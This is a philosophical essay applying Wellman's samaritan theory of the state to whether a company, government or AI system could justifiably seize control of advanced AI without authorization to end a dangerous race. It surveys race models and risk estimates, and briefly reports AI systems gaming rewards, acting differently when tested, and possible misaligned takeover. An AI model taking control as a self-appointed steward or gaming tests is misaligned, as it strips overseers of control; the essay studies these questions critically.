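# Can rescue from a dangerous AI race justify coercion without authorization?

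## What is the samaritan theory of the state?

The samaritan theory of the state tries to explain why a government may force people to do things they never agreed to do. The philosopher Christopher Heath Wellman introduced it in 1996. He argues that people without a state would live in serious danger and that only a coercive state can save them. He justifies this coercion by appealing to ordinary morality, which allows a rescuer to override someone's rights when a life is at stake and the burden on that person is not unreasonable. The name refers to the biblical parable of the good Samaritan, who stops to help an injured stranger.

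Wellman was writing about taxes, courts and police, but someone might apply his reasoning to a different emergency. Companies and states are competing to build ever more capable artificial intelligence, which gives each of them a reason to spend less on safety. If this race threatened catastrophe, a company or government might seize control of the technology without asking anyone and call the seizure a rescue. Whether that would be right depends on the conditions Wellman attaches to a rescue, which are easiest to see in his original case, the state.

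### Coercion without consent

Wellman opens *Samaritanism and the Duty to Obey the Law*, his half of a 2005 book with the philosopher A. John Simmons, by recalling a bumper sticker he saw as a child that read "Taxation is slavery!" He does not believe that citizens are slaves, but he later came to find the comparison surprisingly hard to dismiss. A slave owner takes the fruits of other people's labor by force and without their consent. A state does the same with part of its citizens' income, and spends some of the money on its power to keep doing so. A government that takes a third of someone's income then looks rather like an owner who enslaves people for a third of their working lives. Wellman wants to know what the difference is, and the usual answers disappoint him.

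Consent does not distinguish most citizens from slaves, because most citizens have not consented either. A state could not function if it coerced only those who had, since it has to impose its rules on virtually everyone in its territory. The benefits of government do not justify coercion either. Slaves also get food and shelter, and an investment company may not seize a person's savings even if it will manage them better. People have a right to choose whether they want a benefit and in what form, so coercing them for their own good is paternalism. Wellman adds that some people may not benefit at all, such as the rugged individualist who would rather take her chances alone. Even if most citizens feel attached to their country or content with their lot, that does not justify coercing them, because an owner whose slaves were content would still have no right to own them.

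Anyone who thinks some states may coerce people must therefore give the anarchist, who thinks none may, a better reason than these. This demand rests on a presumption that Wellman calls dominion: people may run their own lives as they wish, so long as they respect others' rights, until someone gives a good enough reason to interfere. Hessler, in *Liberal Rights and Responsibilities*, a review of Wellman's collected essays, describes dominion as the starting point of Wellman's work on many topics, and anarchism as the conclusion if no such reason is found.

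Wellman argues that the state may coerce a citizen because everyone else would be in peril without a state, and that this peril limits her rights. She cannot complain of paternalism, because the state is not coercing her for her own good. Klosko (2003), in *Samaritanism and Political Obligation*, contrasts this view with older theories based on gratitude or fair play, which hold that a citizen owes obedience in return for benefits she receives herself.

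### Life without a state

Wellman's defense rests on three claims: states supply vitally important benefits, only states could supply them, and states can do so without imposing unreasonable burdens on the people they coerce. Renzo (2008) observes in *Duties of Samaritanism and Political Obligation* that the third claim is only partly factual, since it includes the idea that nobody could rightly refuse to bear those burdens.

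To show the benefits of the state, Wellman imagines that it disappears. Philosophers call the resulting condition the state of nature, meaning life without a common power to make, apply and enforce rules. He expects it to be terrible even if most people mean well. His three sources of chaos come from the social contract tradition, whose thinkers derive the state from a real or imagined agreement among people living without a state.

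Without a state, there would be no settled rules. Suppose everyone accepts that people own the fruits of their labor. They could then agree on who owns a fish that someone has just pulled out of the sea. But the principle settles very little about most modern property, which exists only because of an elaborate system of commerce and equally elaborate rules. Decent people would fill in the missing rules differently, each side would sincerely believe it was right, and some of the quarrels would turn violent.

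Without a state, nothing would deter people who do not mean well either. Many already break the law despite police and prisons, and more would without them. Wellman worries more about how everyone else would respond. Victims who can neither punish a thief nor prevent the next theft may start stealing to recover what they think they are owed. People who have not yet been robbed can see that it is foolish to work for goods that others can take, so they put their effort into guarding what they have or striking first. As people produce less, they become more tempted to steal what remains and more afraid.

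There would also be no impartial judge, so a victim who catches the person she blames would have to punish them herself. She may have the wrong person, because anger and a personal stake in revenge lower her standard of proof. She may also punish too harshly. Even if she makes neither mistake, the wrongdoer may honestly believe that she has made both. In Wellman's example, Jane punishes Jennifer, and Jennifer's friends and family retaliate because they regard the punishment as a wrong. Jane's side believes the punishment was just, so they regard the retaliation as a second crime against Jane. The conflict continues this way until it becomes what Wellman calls "a bloody mess".

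Wellman matches these gaps to the legislative, executive and judicial branches of government. He argues that each gap aggravates the others, so their combined effect is worse than the sum of their separate effects. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes called life in such a condition "solitary, poore, nasty, brutish, and short". Wellman accepts this general picture, though he is willing to dispute its details.

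Most of this is reasoning about incentives. The empirical support is a broad observation about what happens when a disaster or an upheaval temporarily puts the police out of action. Wellman also limits the claim to "the vast majority of us" and exempts small, close-knit communities. These exceptions weaken the theory less than one might expect, because it justifies coercion by the danger to others. A state may therefore coerce a rugged individualist who would do perfectly well alone, for the sake of neighbors who would not.

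An anarchist could accept that the danger is real but deny that only a state can prevent it. Libertarian writers such as David Friedman have proposed that private companies could take over the state's main functions, including protection. Wellman replies, in Renzo's summary, that such companies would never sign up everybody, so none of them could set one body of rules for all, enforce it uniformly and judge disputes under it without bias. Each company would exist to protect its own clients, so a quarrel between clients of different companies would become a quarrel between the companies, repeating the original problem on a larger scale.

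### The car and the bus

This shows at most that states are extremely useful, and the investment company could claim the same. Wellman uses an example involving a car to get from usefulness to permission.

Amy has a seizure and will survive only if Beth gets her to the nearest hospital immediately. The only car nearby belongs to Cathy, who is not around to ask. Wellman thinks Beth may take it, and Renzo, who is otherwise a critic, expects most people to agree. Wellman's reason is that the urgency of Beth's errand "outweighs Cathy's normally decisive dominion over her self-regarding affairs".

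If a taxi is available, Beth may not take Cathy's car, because she can save Amy without it. Nor may she chop off one of Cathy's arms, even if that is the only way to save Amy, because the harm to Cathy would be unreasonable. Amy is in as much danger in these cases as in the original one, so her need alone cannot entitle Beth to act.

Wellman then likens the state to Beth. It may coerce each citizen because nothing else will save the others from a lawless environment, and because the coercion does not burden that citizen too heavily. Each citizen is in Cathy's position when the state coerces them and in Amy's when it coerces someone else.

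Cathy is merely absent, whereas some citizens loudly object to what the state makes them do. Renzo notes that "nonconsensual" can mean either without consent or despite dissent, and that only the former describes Cathy. He does not count this against Wellman, because he thinks Beth could take the car even if Cathy were standing beside it and refusing. A reader who disagrees has reason to reject Wellman's argument at this point, because a state must be able to coerce people who object, not only those who have not yet expressed a view.

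The numbers also differ, since Cathy gives up one thing once and saves one person, while a state needs contributions from millions. Wellman (2001), in *Toward a Liberal Theory of Political Obligation*, had already offered a model closer to political life. As Klosko recounts it, a group needs a bus to escape danger, and three women each own a part of one. A mechanic may take the three parts, assemble the bus and carry everyone to safety, and the state may likewise force the women to hand over their parts.

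The bus example resembles law in two ways that the car example does not. One part saves nobody without the others, just as one person's obedience secures no peace if nobody else obeys. The owners of the parts also ride on the bus, just as taxpayers live under the laws they pay for. For Wellman, the mechanic may take one woman's part because the rest of the group is in danger, not because she gets a seat in return. If her seat were the justification, the case would be like that of the investment company again. Wellman considers her seat only when he asks whether the burden on her is reasonable, which Klosko regards as a return to paternalism.

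Hessler complains that Wellman sometimes treats the justice of institutions as if it were ethics between individuals on a larger scale. She makes an exception for the bus case, which she thinks does illustrate how a duty of rescue among individuals can justify "a very limited state", though such a state would do less than modern governments do. She also finds an unresolved tension in Wellman's argument, which starts from dominion, a right against interference, and later gives a central place to rights to assistance. If Amy had a right to help all along, then Cathy's dominion over her car was never as complete as the starting point implied. This suggests that the car case is less a proof from libertarian premises than a reason to doubt them, although it does not show that Beth should leave the car alone.

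### The argument in order

With the factual claims and the moral principle both in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. A rescuer may do what is necessary to save someone from serious peril, even by overriding another person's rights, if the cost to that person is not unreasonable. This is the samaritan principle.
2. Without a state, people would be in serious peril.
3. Nothing less coercive than a state would save them.
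4. A state is likely to save them.
5. A state can do so without imposing unreasonable costs on the people it coerces.
6. Therefore a state may coerce the people in its territory, whether or not they have consented.

Steps 2 to 5 are conditions of peril, necessity, likely success and reasonable burden, and the argument needs all of them. Exceeding one condition does not always make up for failing another. However ill Amy is, Beth may not take the car while the taxi is waiting. It is less clear whether a greater danger allows a rescuer to impose a greater burden. The example of the arm shows only that saving one life does not justify every burden.

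Wellman does not treat likely success as a separate condition. His first claim, that states do supply vital benefits, already includes it. That is enough for his argument because he is defending a kind of institution with a long record of keeping order, however imperfectly. An untried rescuer has no such record. Suppose that Beth cannot drive. Amy is in just as much danger, the car is still the only means of transport, and lending it would burden Cathy little, but Beth would not save Amy by taking it. Peril, necessity and a modest burden can all be present when a rescue is hopeless, so likely success must be a separate condition.

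Critics disagree about which step of the argument is weakest. Defenders of private protection dispute step 3. Renzo accepts much of Wellman's factual case but thinks the claim about cost is probably its most controversial part. His own objections concern what would follow if the argument worked, in particular whether a state founded on rescue could favor its own citizens over needier foreigners.

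### Permission to coerce and duty to obey

Step 6 gives the state only a moral permission to coerce, which is what Wellman means by legitimacy. Political obligation, a moral duty to obey the law as such, needs a separate argument. Many people assume that citizens have a duty to obey any government with a right to rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* places Wellman's 1996 article among the dissenting views, on which legitimate authority creates a duty to obey only if some further moral condition holds.

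The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld sorted rights into kinds, two of which make this distinction clearer. A claim is a right that places someone else under a duty, while a liberty is only the absence of a duty to refrain. Renzo explains that Wellman gives the state a liberty to coerce its citizens, which means that they have no right against the coercion but not that they have a duty to obey. In the car example, Cathy cannot complain that Beth wronged her by driving off in it, but this does not settle whether Cathy would have to hand over the keys.

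Simmons, who wrote the other half of the 2005 book, uses the words differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguishes the question of whether having a state is morally better than having none from whether a particular state is legitimate, and he holds that a person's obligation to obey depends on her actual consent. On his usage, every step of Wellman's argument could be right and a state could still lack legitimacy. The dispute is partly verbal, but the two also disagree about whether anything short of a person's own agreement can put her under a particular state's authority.

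Wellman derives a duty to obey from the same principle. Renzo, using Simmons's labels, distinguishes the principle's permissive part, which allows a rescuer to coerce, from its requiring part, which obliges people to help. In *Doing One's Fair Share* (2005), the second chapter of his half of the book, Wellman argues that Amy's peril can explain why Beth has a duty to drive her to the hospital and why Cathy has a duty to lend the car. He says such duties are more familiar and less controversial than a right to coerce people during a rescue.

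That remark is a concession about the part of the theory that justifies the state, and the law gives it some support. The legal philosopher Leslie Green, who admires Wellman's work but thinks it mistaken, questions the label "samaritan" in *A Lenten thought on good Samaritans* (2020). He points out that legal systems encourage help in two ways. Some, more often in the civil-law tradition than in the common law, impose a duty of easy rescue. Others have "good Samaritan statutes", which protect certain people from liability when a good-faith attempt to help goes wrong. A duty of rescue would require Beth to help Amy, and a statute might shield her if she helped badly, but neither covers taking a car from Cathy, who has done nothing wrong. Most people's confidence that Beth may take the car comes from the case itself, and it is strongest where the loss is small and temporary.

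Even a firm duty to help does not establish a duty to obey the law. If one citizen stops paying taxes, the state does not collapse and nobody returns to the state of nature, so that citizen's payment was not rescuing anyone. Wellman therefore adds a principle of fairness, which requires those who share in a cooperative scheme to do their part and not leave the burden to others. Obedience then becomes each person's fair share of what the summary of Wellman and Simmons's *Is There a Duty to Obey the Law?* (2005) calls a "communal samaritan chore". The duty extends only to the just laws of a legitimate regime. Someone who rejects the principle of fairness can still accept that a state may coerce its subjects, but would deny that they are bound to obey it.

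### From 1996 to 2005

Wellman built the theory in that order. His 1996 article, "Liberalism, Samaritanism, and Political Legitimacy", concerned the permission to coerce. It also distinguished his view from that of the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who had written at length on duties to rescue. According to Renzo, Feinberg derives these duties from a principle about preventing harm, whereas Wellman relies on a separate principle about benefiting others.

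The 2001 article addresses political obligation, using the bus example and the appeal to fairness. It also contains an earlier version of the car case, in which the patient has a heart attack and the rescuer returns the car with an apologetic note. Returning the car matters more than the note, and Klosko remarks that the case would look quite different if the car never came back.

In the 2005 book, Wellman and Simmons write four chapters each. Wellman begins with the case against anarchism, then discusses fair shares, just and unjust laws, and how to confront injustice. He acknowledges that his opening argument, if it succeeds, refutes political anarchism, the view that states may not coerce, but not philosophical anarchism, which denies the duty to obey. In a later chapter he addresses the objection that rescue is too narrow a basis for much of what states do, since some laws demand very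 large sacrifices and others save nobody from peril. He tests the theory there on compulsory voting and military conscription. Simmons replies that this attempt to explain a duty to obey fails, as do all the others. He defends a strong form of philosophical anarchism. On this view, every existing state lacks legitimacy, and the mere fact that a state has made a law gives people no strong moral reason to obey it.

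### What a steward might see in it

Suppose that a company, a state, a coalition or even an AI system takes control of advanced AI and says that it holds that control for everyone's sake. Nobody appointed this steward. It has no vote, law or treaty to point to, and if the danger is close there may be no time to obtain one. Beth has no authorization either, but she doesn't need it. She may help Amy without being asked and, if Renzo is right, may take Cathy's car even if Cathy refuses. She is entitled to the car because a life is in danger, there is no taxi, she has a good chance of reaching the hospital, and Cathy can bear the loss. A steward could try to describe an AI race in the same terms, with the world's population as Amy and also, less comfortably, as Cathy. This would extend Wellman's argument, which he makes in defense of states. If the description were accurate, the steward's lack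 of authorization would be no objection.

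## Is an AI race a peril like the state of nature?

A steward who claims to be rescuing the world must show that the world is in peril. For Wellman, the peril comes from the absence of government. The steward would instead point to the AI race, and would have to explain how companies and states that all want to survive could endanger one another and everyone else.

### Why racers cut corners

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, formalizes the idea with a model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The outcome then depends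 only on the winner's safety level. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

Each team also has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and μ. If μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and if it is small, a team can win by skimping on safety. Enmity, written e, measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

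Suppose two teams are racing with μ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time, no disaster happens, and each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety level to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 percent. One in ten of those wins would end in disaster, but the team's expected payoff still rises to about 0.536. The other team has the same reason to cut its safety level, and then the first has a reason to cut again. They stop when both reach 0.5. From there, a further cut of 0.1 would again raise a team's chance of winning to 59.5 percent, but its expected payoff would fall from 0.25 to 0.238. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing its own choice alone. The risk of disaster has risen from zero to one half, and each team's expected payoff is half what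 it would be if both took full precautions.

The general formula comes from comparing the gain and loss from a small cut in safety, ε. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se, where s is the safety level. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, where n is the number of teams, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that number exceeds 1, teams choose full safety. More teams and more enmity therefore make the race more dangerous. Five teams with the same values of μ and e would choose a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 percent risk of disaster. Two teams with half the enmity would take full precautions.

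Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge can also make the race more dangerous. In the example with two hostile teams, the risk rises from one half to two thirds, whether each team learns only its own capability or both teams'. A team that knows it is weak has to take chances, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. With an enmity of 0.5, the risk is zero if teams know nothing about capabilities, about 42 percent if they know everyone's, and about 56 percent if they know only their own. Adding teams generally raises the risk, but it can lower it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take chances and a weak team seldom beats many rivals.

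This shows how competition could multiply a danger, but the danger itself is an assumption of the model. The model also leaves out bystanders, who have no team or payoff but would suffer the disaster with everyone else.

### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) considers a race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then superintelligence. AGI is AI that matches the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence would be far more capable than humans at almost all of them. The paper identifies three dangers. A country that races may be overtaken, since at most one can win. The race may lead to war. And humans may lose control of the AI, whoever builds it.

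Being overtaken is bad for the loser, but it puts the rest of the world in peril only if the winner abuses its position. War is a wider danger. A race would speed up the automation of weapons and leave less time to think in a crisis. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so each side might expect to win a war. A state that feared a decisive breakthrough by its rival might attack first. Rendall and colleagues have doubts about this last possibility, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and because both countries have nuclear weapons. They worry more that a race would aggravate the dispute over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

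Their third danger comes from how developers train AI. Training rewards a system for what it does without revealing why it does it, and many different goals could produce the same good behavior. An AI with almost any goal would have a use for power and a reason to resist being switched off. Some AI systems have already knowingly broken rules in pursuit of a reward, and leading models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes adjust their behavior. A race would draw researchers away from these problems and leave less time to solve them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that if racing doubles the pace of development, safety researchers have only half as long to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it.

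They also argue that control over AI would not be enough to prevent a catastrophe, which they define as the loss of at least 100 million lives or something comparably bad. They list five ways AI could cause one. Misaligned AI, whose goals conflict with those of its makers, could take over. Someone could misuse AI that obeys perfectly. A frightened state could start a preventive war. Smaller disruptions could accumulate until societies collapse. Or people could gradually hand over power to AI because their competitors were doing so. Obedient AI rules out only the first of these. The risk of misuse should be especially awkward for a steward, since it would control the AI.

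### The case for racing

Some people conclude instead that the safest course is to win the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 forecast reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington, argued that a country with a comfortable lead could give up part of it to work on safety at the critical moment, then negotiate from strength. Others argue that safety researchers need to study the most advanced systems, so slowing development would also slow their work. The investor Marc Andreessen, quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, considers Chinese dominance the greatest risk. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic and has called for developers to pace themselves, also regards a Chinese lead as a grave danger. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) finds that claim "more asserted than demonstrated".

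Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner's plan needs several things to go right. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and would then have to accept American terms or lose power without intolerable harm. Once it had won, the American government would have to care about safety and remain democratic, even though a monopoly on superintelligence would help a would-be dictator at home.

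Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the dispute with payoffs whose order matters more than their size. On the racers' view, each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither raced. To account for the added risks, they lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a small lead may not bring dominance and rivals can steal or sabotage the leader's AI.

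Under the revised payoffs, a country that expects its rival to hold back gains nothing by racing. The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. A country that races still never does worse than if it had held back, and it does better if its rival races. The paper's case therefore depends on the further claim that holding back makes a rival less likely to race. The paper leaves open what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless, and notes that extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory, which could change the order of the payoffs.

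So it matters whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues think it does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China does not talk or act in public like a country trying to get there first. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who says the story of such a race comes almost entirely from people and organizations associated with the United States. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, he says that American companies are racing toward AGI while China's strategy puts long-term development first. The United States has not raced consistently either, since it has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports to China.

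The intentions of Chinese companies are harder to judge. Alibaba had publicly embraced superintelligence by October 2025, according to CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025). *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Chinese developers wanted to close the gap in AI that improves itself. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". It also reports that President Trump, a day after meeting President Xi in November, said the two had agreed on joint guardrails for AI.

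This weakens a steward's claim to be ending a race between superpowers that is already under way. A steward who seizes control to get ahead of China might give China its first good reason to race. The world may still be unsafe, though, because companies can race while their governments hesitate.

### What the race shares with the state of nature

An AI race most resembles Wellman's state of nature in how the trouble starts. In both, each party does what makes sense for itself, and everyone ends up worse off. Rival AI powers also have no shared institutions of the kind whose absence Wellman fears. No legislature decides how much safety is enough, and Rendall and colleagues expect even responsible developers to disagree about it. No executive punishes a country that neglects safety, and no court settles whether it did.

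An AI race can be dangerous even if no one has bad motives, and so can the state of nature. A government that sincerely believes its rival would impose lasting tyranny has an enmity close to 1, even if it feels no hatred. If the rival believes the same about that government, both will take great risks with a clear conscience. Wellman's decent people, who fight because they disagree about what justice requires, are in much the same position.

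Far fewer parties pose a threat in an AI race than in the state of nature, where nearly everyone is both a threat and a victim. A few companies and two superpowers create most of the danger, and some eight billion people share it. Wellman's exception for close-knit communities hardly applies, since rival laboratories are not close-knit. Still, a few parties can negotiate where millions cannot, so a steward has less reason to say that only force will work.

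The small number also changes who the steward would be coercing. Cathy did nothing to cause Amy's seizure, whereas a company in the race helps cause the peril. Stopping that company is more like taking the keys from a reckless driver than borrowing a stranger's car, and it can be defended without a samaritan principle. The steward needs Wellman's argument to justify the power it would hold over everyone else.

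The biggest difference is that an AI race takes place in a world of states. Companies racing within one country are already subject to a government that could make and enforce rules for them. If it doesn't, the problem is a government that won't act, which a steward cannot describe as having no government. The comparison works better between countries, since they have no common government. But people in those countries still have police, courts and full shops. Life during an AI race may be comfortable until the race goes wrong, if it ever does, whereas life in the state of nature would be miserable every day.

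### If Amy will probably be fine

In the original case, Amy will die unless Beth acts. Suppose instead that Amy has hit her head, and that one in ten people with her symptoms die without treatment. Most people would probably still let Beth take the car. If the chance is one in a hundred, the answer is less obvious, but Cathy would lose only an afternoon's use of a car she isn't using, which seems minor compared with a 1 percent chance of death. If the chance is one in a million, Beth surely may not take the car. Everyday life is full of risks that small, and Cathy would hardly own the car if each of them entitled a stranger to take it.

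The samaritan principle requires serious peril but sets no threshold of probability. In *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, David Miller describes an onlooker who sees a bather thrashing about alarmingly and jumps in when the lifeguard won't move. Nobody would tell the onlooker to make sure first that the bather was drowning. But if Amy could safely wait two minutes, and a two-minute call to a nurse would settle whether she was in danger, Beth should call before taking anything.

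The lower the victim's risk of dying, the smaller the burden a rescuer may impose. If a hundred Beths took a hundred cars to save a hundred Amys, each with a 1 percent risk of dying, on average one Amy would live who would otherwise have died. Saving one life seems to justify a hundred lost afternoons, but a hundred wrecked cars are harder to justify. Beth may not cut off Cathy's arm even when Amy is certain to die otherwise, so she may not do it when Amy's risk is only 1 percent.

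For a population of eight billion, a 1 percent risk of death means 80 million expected deaths. If each person faced that risk separately, about 80 million people would almost certainly die, and a successful rescuer could be sure of saving many of them. With the worst AI catastrophe, the risk is shared, so either everyone would die or no one would. A steward who removed that risk would have a 99 percent chance of having coerced the whole world without saving a life, and a 1 percent chance of having saved everyone.

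Someone who adds up lives will think the two cases equally urgent, or think the shared catastrophe worse because it would leave nobody to rebuild. If we instead compare individuals' claims one at a time, nobody in either case has a stronger claim than a person facing a 1 percent risk of death, so the steward may impose on each person only what such a risk can justify. That risk might justify inspections, taxes and a long wait for better AI, but it would justify much less than certain death would. On both views, the steward may count only the risk that it removes. If it would reduce a 10 percent risk to 7 percent, only the reduction of 3 percentage points counts toward justifying the coercion.

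### Nobody agrees on the number

Beth can see Amy, but anyone who wants to know how likely an AI catastrophe is must rely on forecasts, which vary enormously. Rendall and colleagues use a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave AI a 50 percent chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people now expect this within a decade. Forty percent of the AI researchers surveyed thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. That figure is a share of respondents, not a probability of disaster, and AI might seek power but fail to get it. The answers predate three years of very fast progress. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023, concluded that nobody could be extremely confident either that misaligned, power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

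Skeptics doubt the danger for several reasons. James Fearon and Paul Scharre, who write on international security, point out that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production before they change anything, which would slow down even a superintelligence. Fearon also asks how anyone can usefully define something that nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that viruses were once hard to conceive of too. Another complaint, in Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the suffering that AI causes now. That is a reason to care about present harms, but it does not make future ones less likely.

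The weakest reason is the claim that progress has stalled. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* said AI had reached a plateau, but that claim is now out of date. By June 2026, Chow reported, Anthropic was saying that its Mythos model was edging closer to "recursive self-improvement". AI agents now do a crucial part of the work of building AI.

Official opinion in China is no more settled. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Beijing dismissed American warnings as fearmongering and worried more that people would use AI to tear society apart. Two months later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take this as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

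Disagreement alone does not forbid a rescue, or one stubborn skeptic could veto any rescue. But a rescuer needs evidence that a reasonable person would act on. If a doctor tells Beth that Amy has only fainted, Beth is not entitled to take the car, even if she sincerely believes otherwise. Wellman can at least cite what happens when the police stop working as evidence that the state of nature is perilous, but a steward has no earlier superintelligence to cite as evidence about an AI race.

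It also matters who estimates the danger. A company that concludes both that the race is deadly and that it should take control has a stake in the answer, like Wellman's victims who act as their own judges. The problem gets worse when there are several possible stewards. Rendall and colleagues use the term "unilateralist's curse" for a race in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome for everyone. The same problem can arise among rescuers. If ten companies estimate the danger honestly but imperfectly, the one that overestimates it most is the most likely to seize control.

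### Rescue at a distance

Even if everyone took a danger seriously, it might not be the kind that a duty of rescue covers. Miller considers rescue a duty of justice, which the victim can claim as a right and a third party may enforce. If a strong swimmer will not help a drowning bather, a non-swimmer on the beach may threaten to throw the swimmer's expensive camera into the sea. But the duty is narrow, because it arises from a direct encounter. The rescuer has come face to face with someone in desperate need and, being close by, is usually the only person who can help. Miller adds that people claim control over the space around them and should accept some responsibility for what happens there. He allows exceptions, such as a drone operator who spots someone in peril through a remote camera and has the only drone in the area. He also lists the samaritan theory of the state among the arguments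 that start from rescue, and warns against stretching the duty to cover large political questions.

An AI catastrophe differs from the beach case in that nobody can say who the victims will be. The same is true of the people whom a state saves from the state of nature. Anyone who rejects the steward because the danger is diffuse should have the same doubt about Wellman's defense of the state.

Miller limits the duty to rescue partly to protect freedom, since a person who had to rescue everyone everywhere would have no life of her own. That is a good reason not to require distant rescues, but it doesn't rule out volunteering for them. The limit matters more for the people who would bear the burden of a rescue. Cathy never meets Amy, so on Miller's account she probably has no enforceable duty to Amy. If Beth may still take the car, as most people think, a rescuer may sometimes impose a burden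 on someone who had no duty to bear it, though this is harder to accept as the burden grows.

Future danger raises a separate difficulty. Miller thinks that a passer-by should pull even Pol Pot out of quicksand unless he is an immediate threat to those around him, and that the harm he might do later is not enough to justify leaving him there. One reason to agree is that there is usually time to prevent later harm in other ways. When there isn't, the delay doesn't seem to matter. If Amy will have a fatal seizure next month unless she gets an injection today, and only Cathy's car can get her to the clinic, Beth's case for taking the car is as strong as it was before.

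The steward could say something similar. Rendall and colleagues believe that the only chance to stop a hostile AI would come before it became superintelligent. If so, waiting for a visible emergency would mean waiting too long. But a steward who acts that early acts when the evidence is weakest and other people still have time to do something.

When several bystanders could save a victim, Miller assigns the duty to all of them together, and their first task is to agree on a fair division of the work. The states and companies that could slow an AI race are in this position, and none of them becomes the sole rescuer by moving first. If the rest refuse to help, a willing bystander has a strong moral reason to attempt the rescue alone. She may also force a lifeguard who is neglecting his job to do it. Miller is unsure whether anyone may force another bystander, who isn't a lifeguard, to take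 the lifeguard's place. He suggests that it might be permissible if the burden on that person were minimal and the benefit very great.

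## Is coercion by a steward necessary, and would it work?

Smith walks past a swimming pool and sees Jones drowning. If she keeps walking, nearly everyone will condemn her. Klosko (2004), in *Duties to assist others and political obligations*, points out that this judgment assumes that Jones has a strong interest in being rescued and that Smith's help is both necessary and sufficient to rescue him. If a lifeguard is already in the water, or if Smith can't swim, the judgment changes.

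Klosko argues that anyone who defends the state as a rescuer must make the same assumptions on a larger scale, namely that people have a strong interest in escaping lawlessness and that state action is both necessary and sufficient to protect them from it. In a note he relaxes the sufficiency condition, requiring only that the attempt be likely to succeed. He accepts a lower chance of success when more is at stake, but nobody has to join an attempt that will almost certainly fail.

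A steward could defend the first assumption fairly easily. Klosko imagines people living in peace on a tropical island, and Smith can fairly decline to save them because they are in no danger. That reason would not apply if a catastrophe were about to kill everyone. But people could also benefit from AI, so a rescue that delayed it could lead to deaths too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later.

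The second assumption is harder to establish. A steward would have to show that its control over advanced AI is necessary to prevent a catastrophe and likely to succeed. Klosko adds that if several methods would work, Smith may choose any that isn't much worse than the rest, but he is discussing how she should help, not whom she may coerce. When a rescue requires coercion, it seems fairer to let the person who would be coerced choose the method. If Cathy offers to drive Amy to the hospital, Beth can't insist on taking the keys. Similarly, a steward can't insist on taking over AI companies' work if the companies can avert the danger by slowing it themselves.

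### Three ways to take control

Aschenbrenner's plan to negotiate from strength depends on the United States and its allies winning the race. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". In the 1980s the superpowers could cut their nuclear arsenals because each would still have thousands of warheads, so neither could gain the upper hand by cheating. With AI, he argues, a few months' lead might be decisive, so the temptation to cheat would be enormous. He therefore wants the democracies to build a lead of perhaps two years and use it to enforce safety norms on everyone else. Once their victory was clear, they would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits, and a guarantee that nobody would interfere in its affairs, if it accepted the rules.

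That offer would come at an awkward time. Aschenbrenner expects tremendous incentives for a first strike, and he proposes the deal partly to head off a desperate attack. But China might realize it had lost just when it had its last chance to benefit from attacking. It would also have to trust a guarantee from a country that could break it at will. His precedent is nuclear nonproliferation, in which the United States offered help with civilian technology and backed the regime with its military power. But that regime rests on a treaty that the Soviet Union helped write, so it is better evidence for an agreement backed by force than for rules dictated by a winner.

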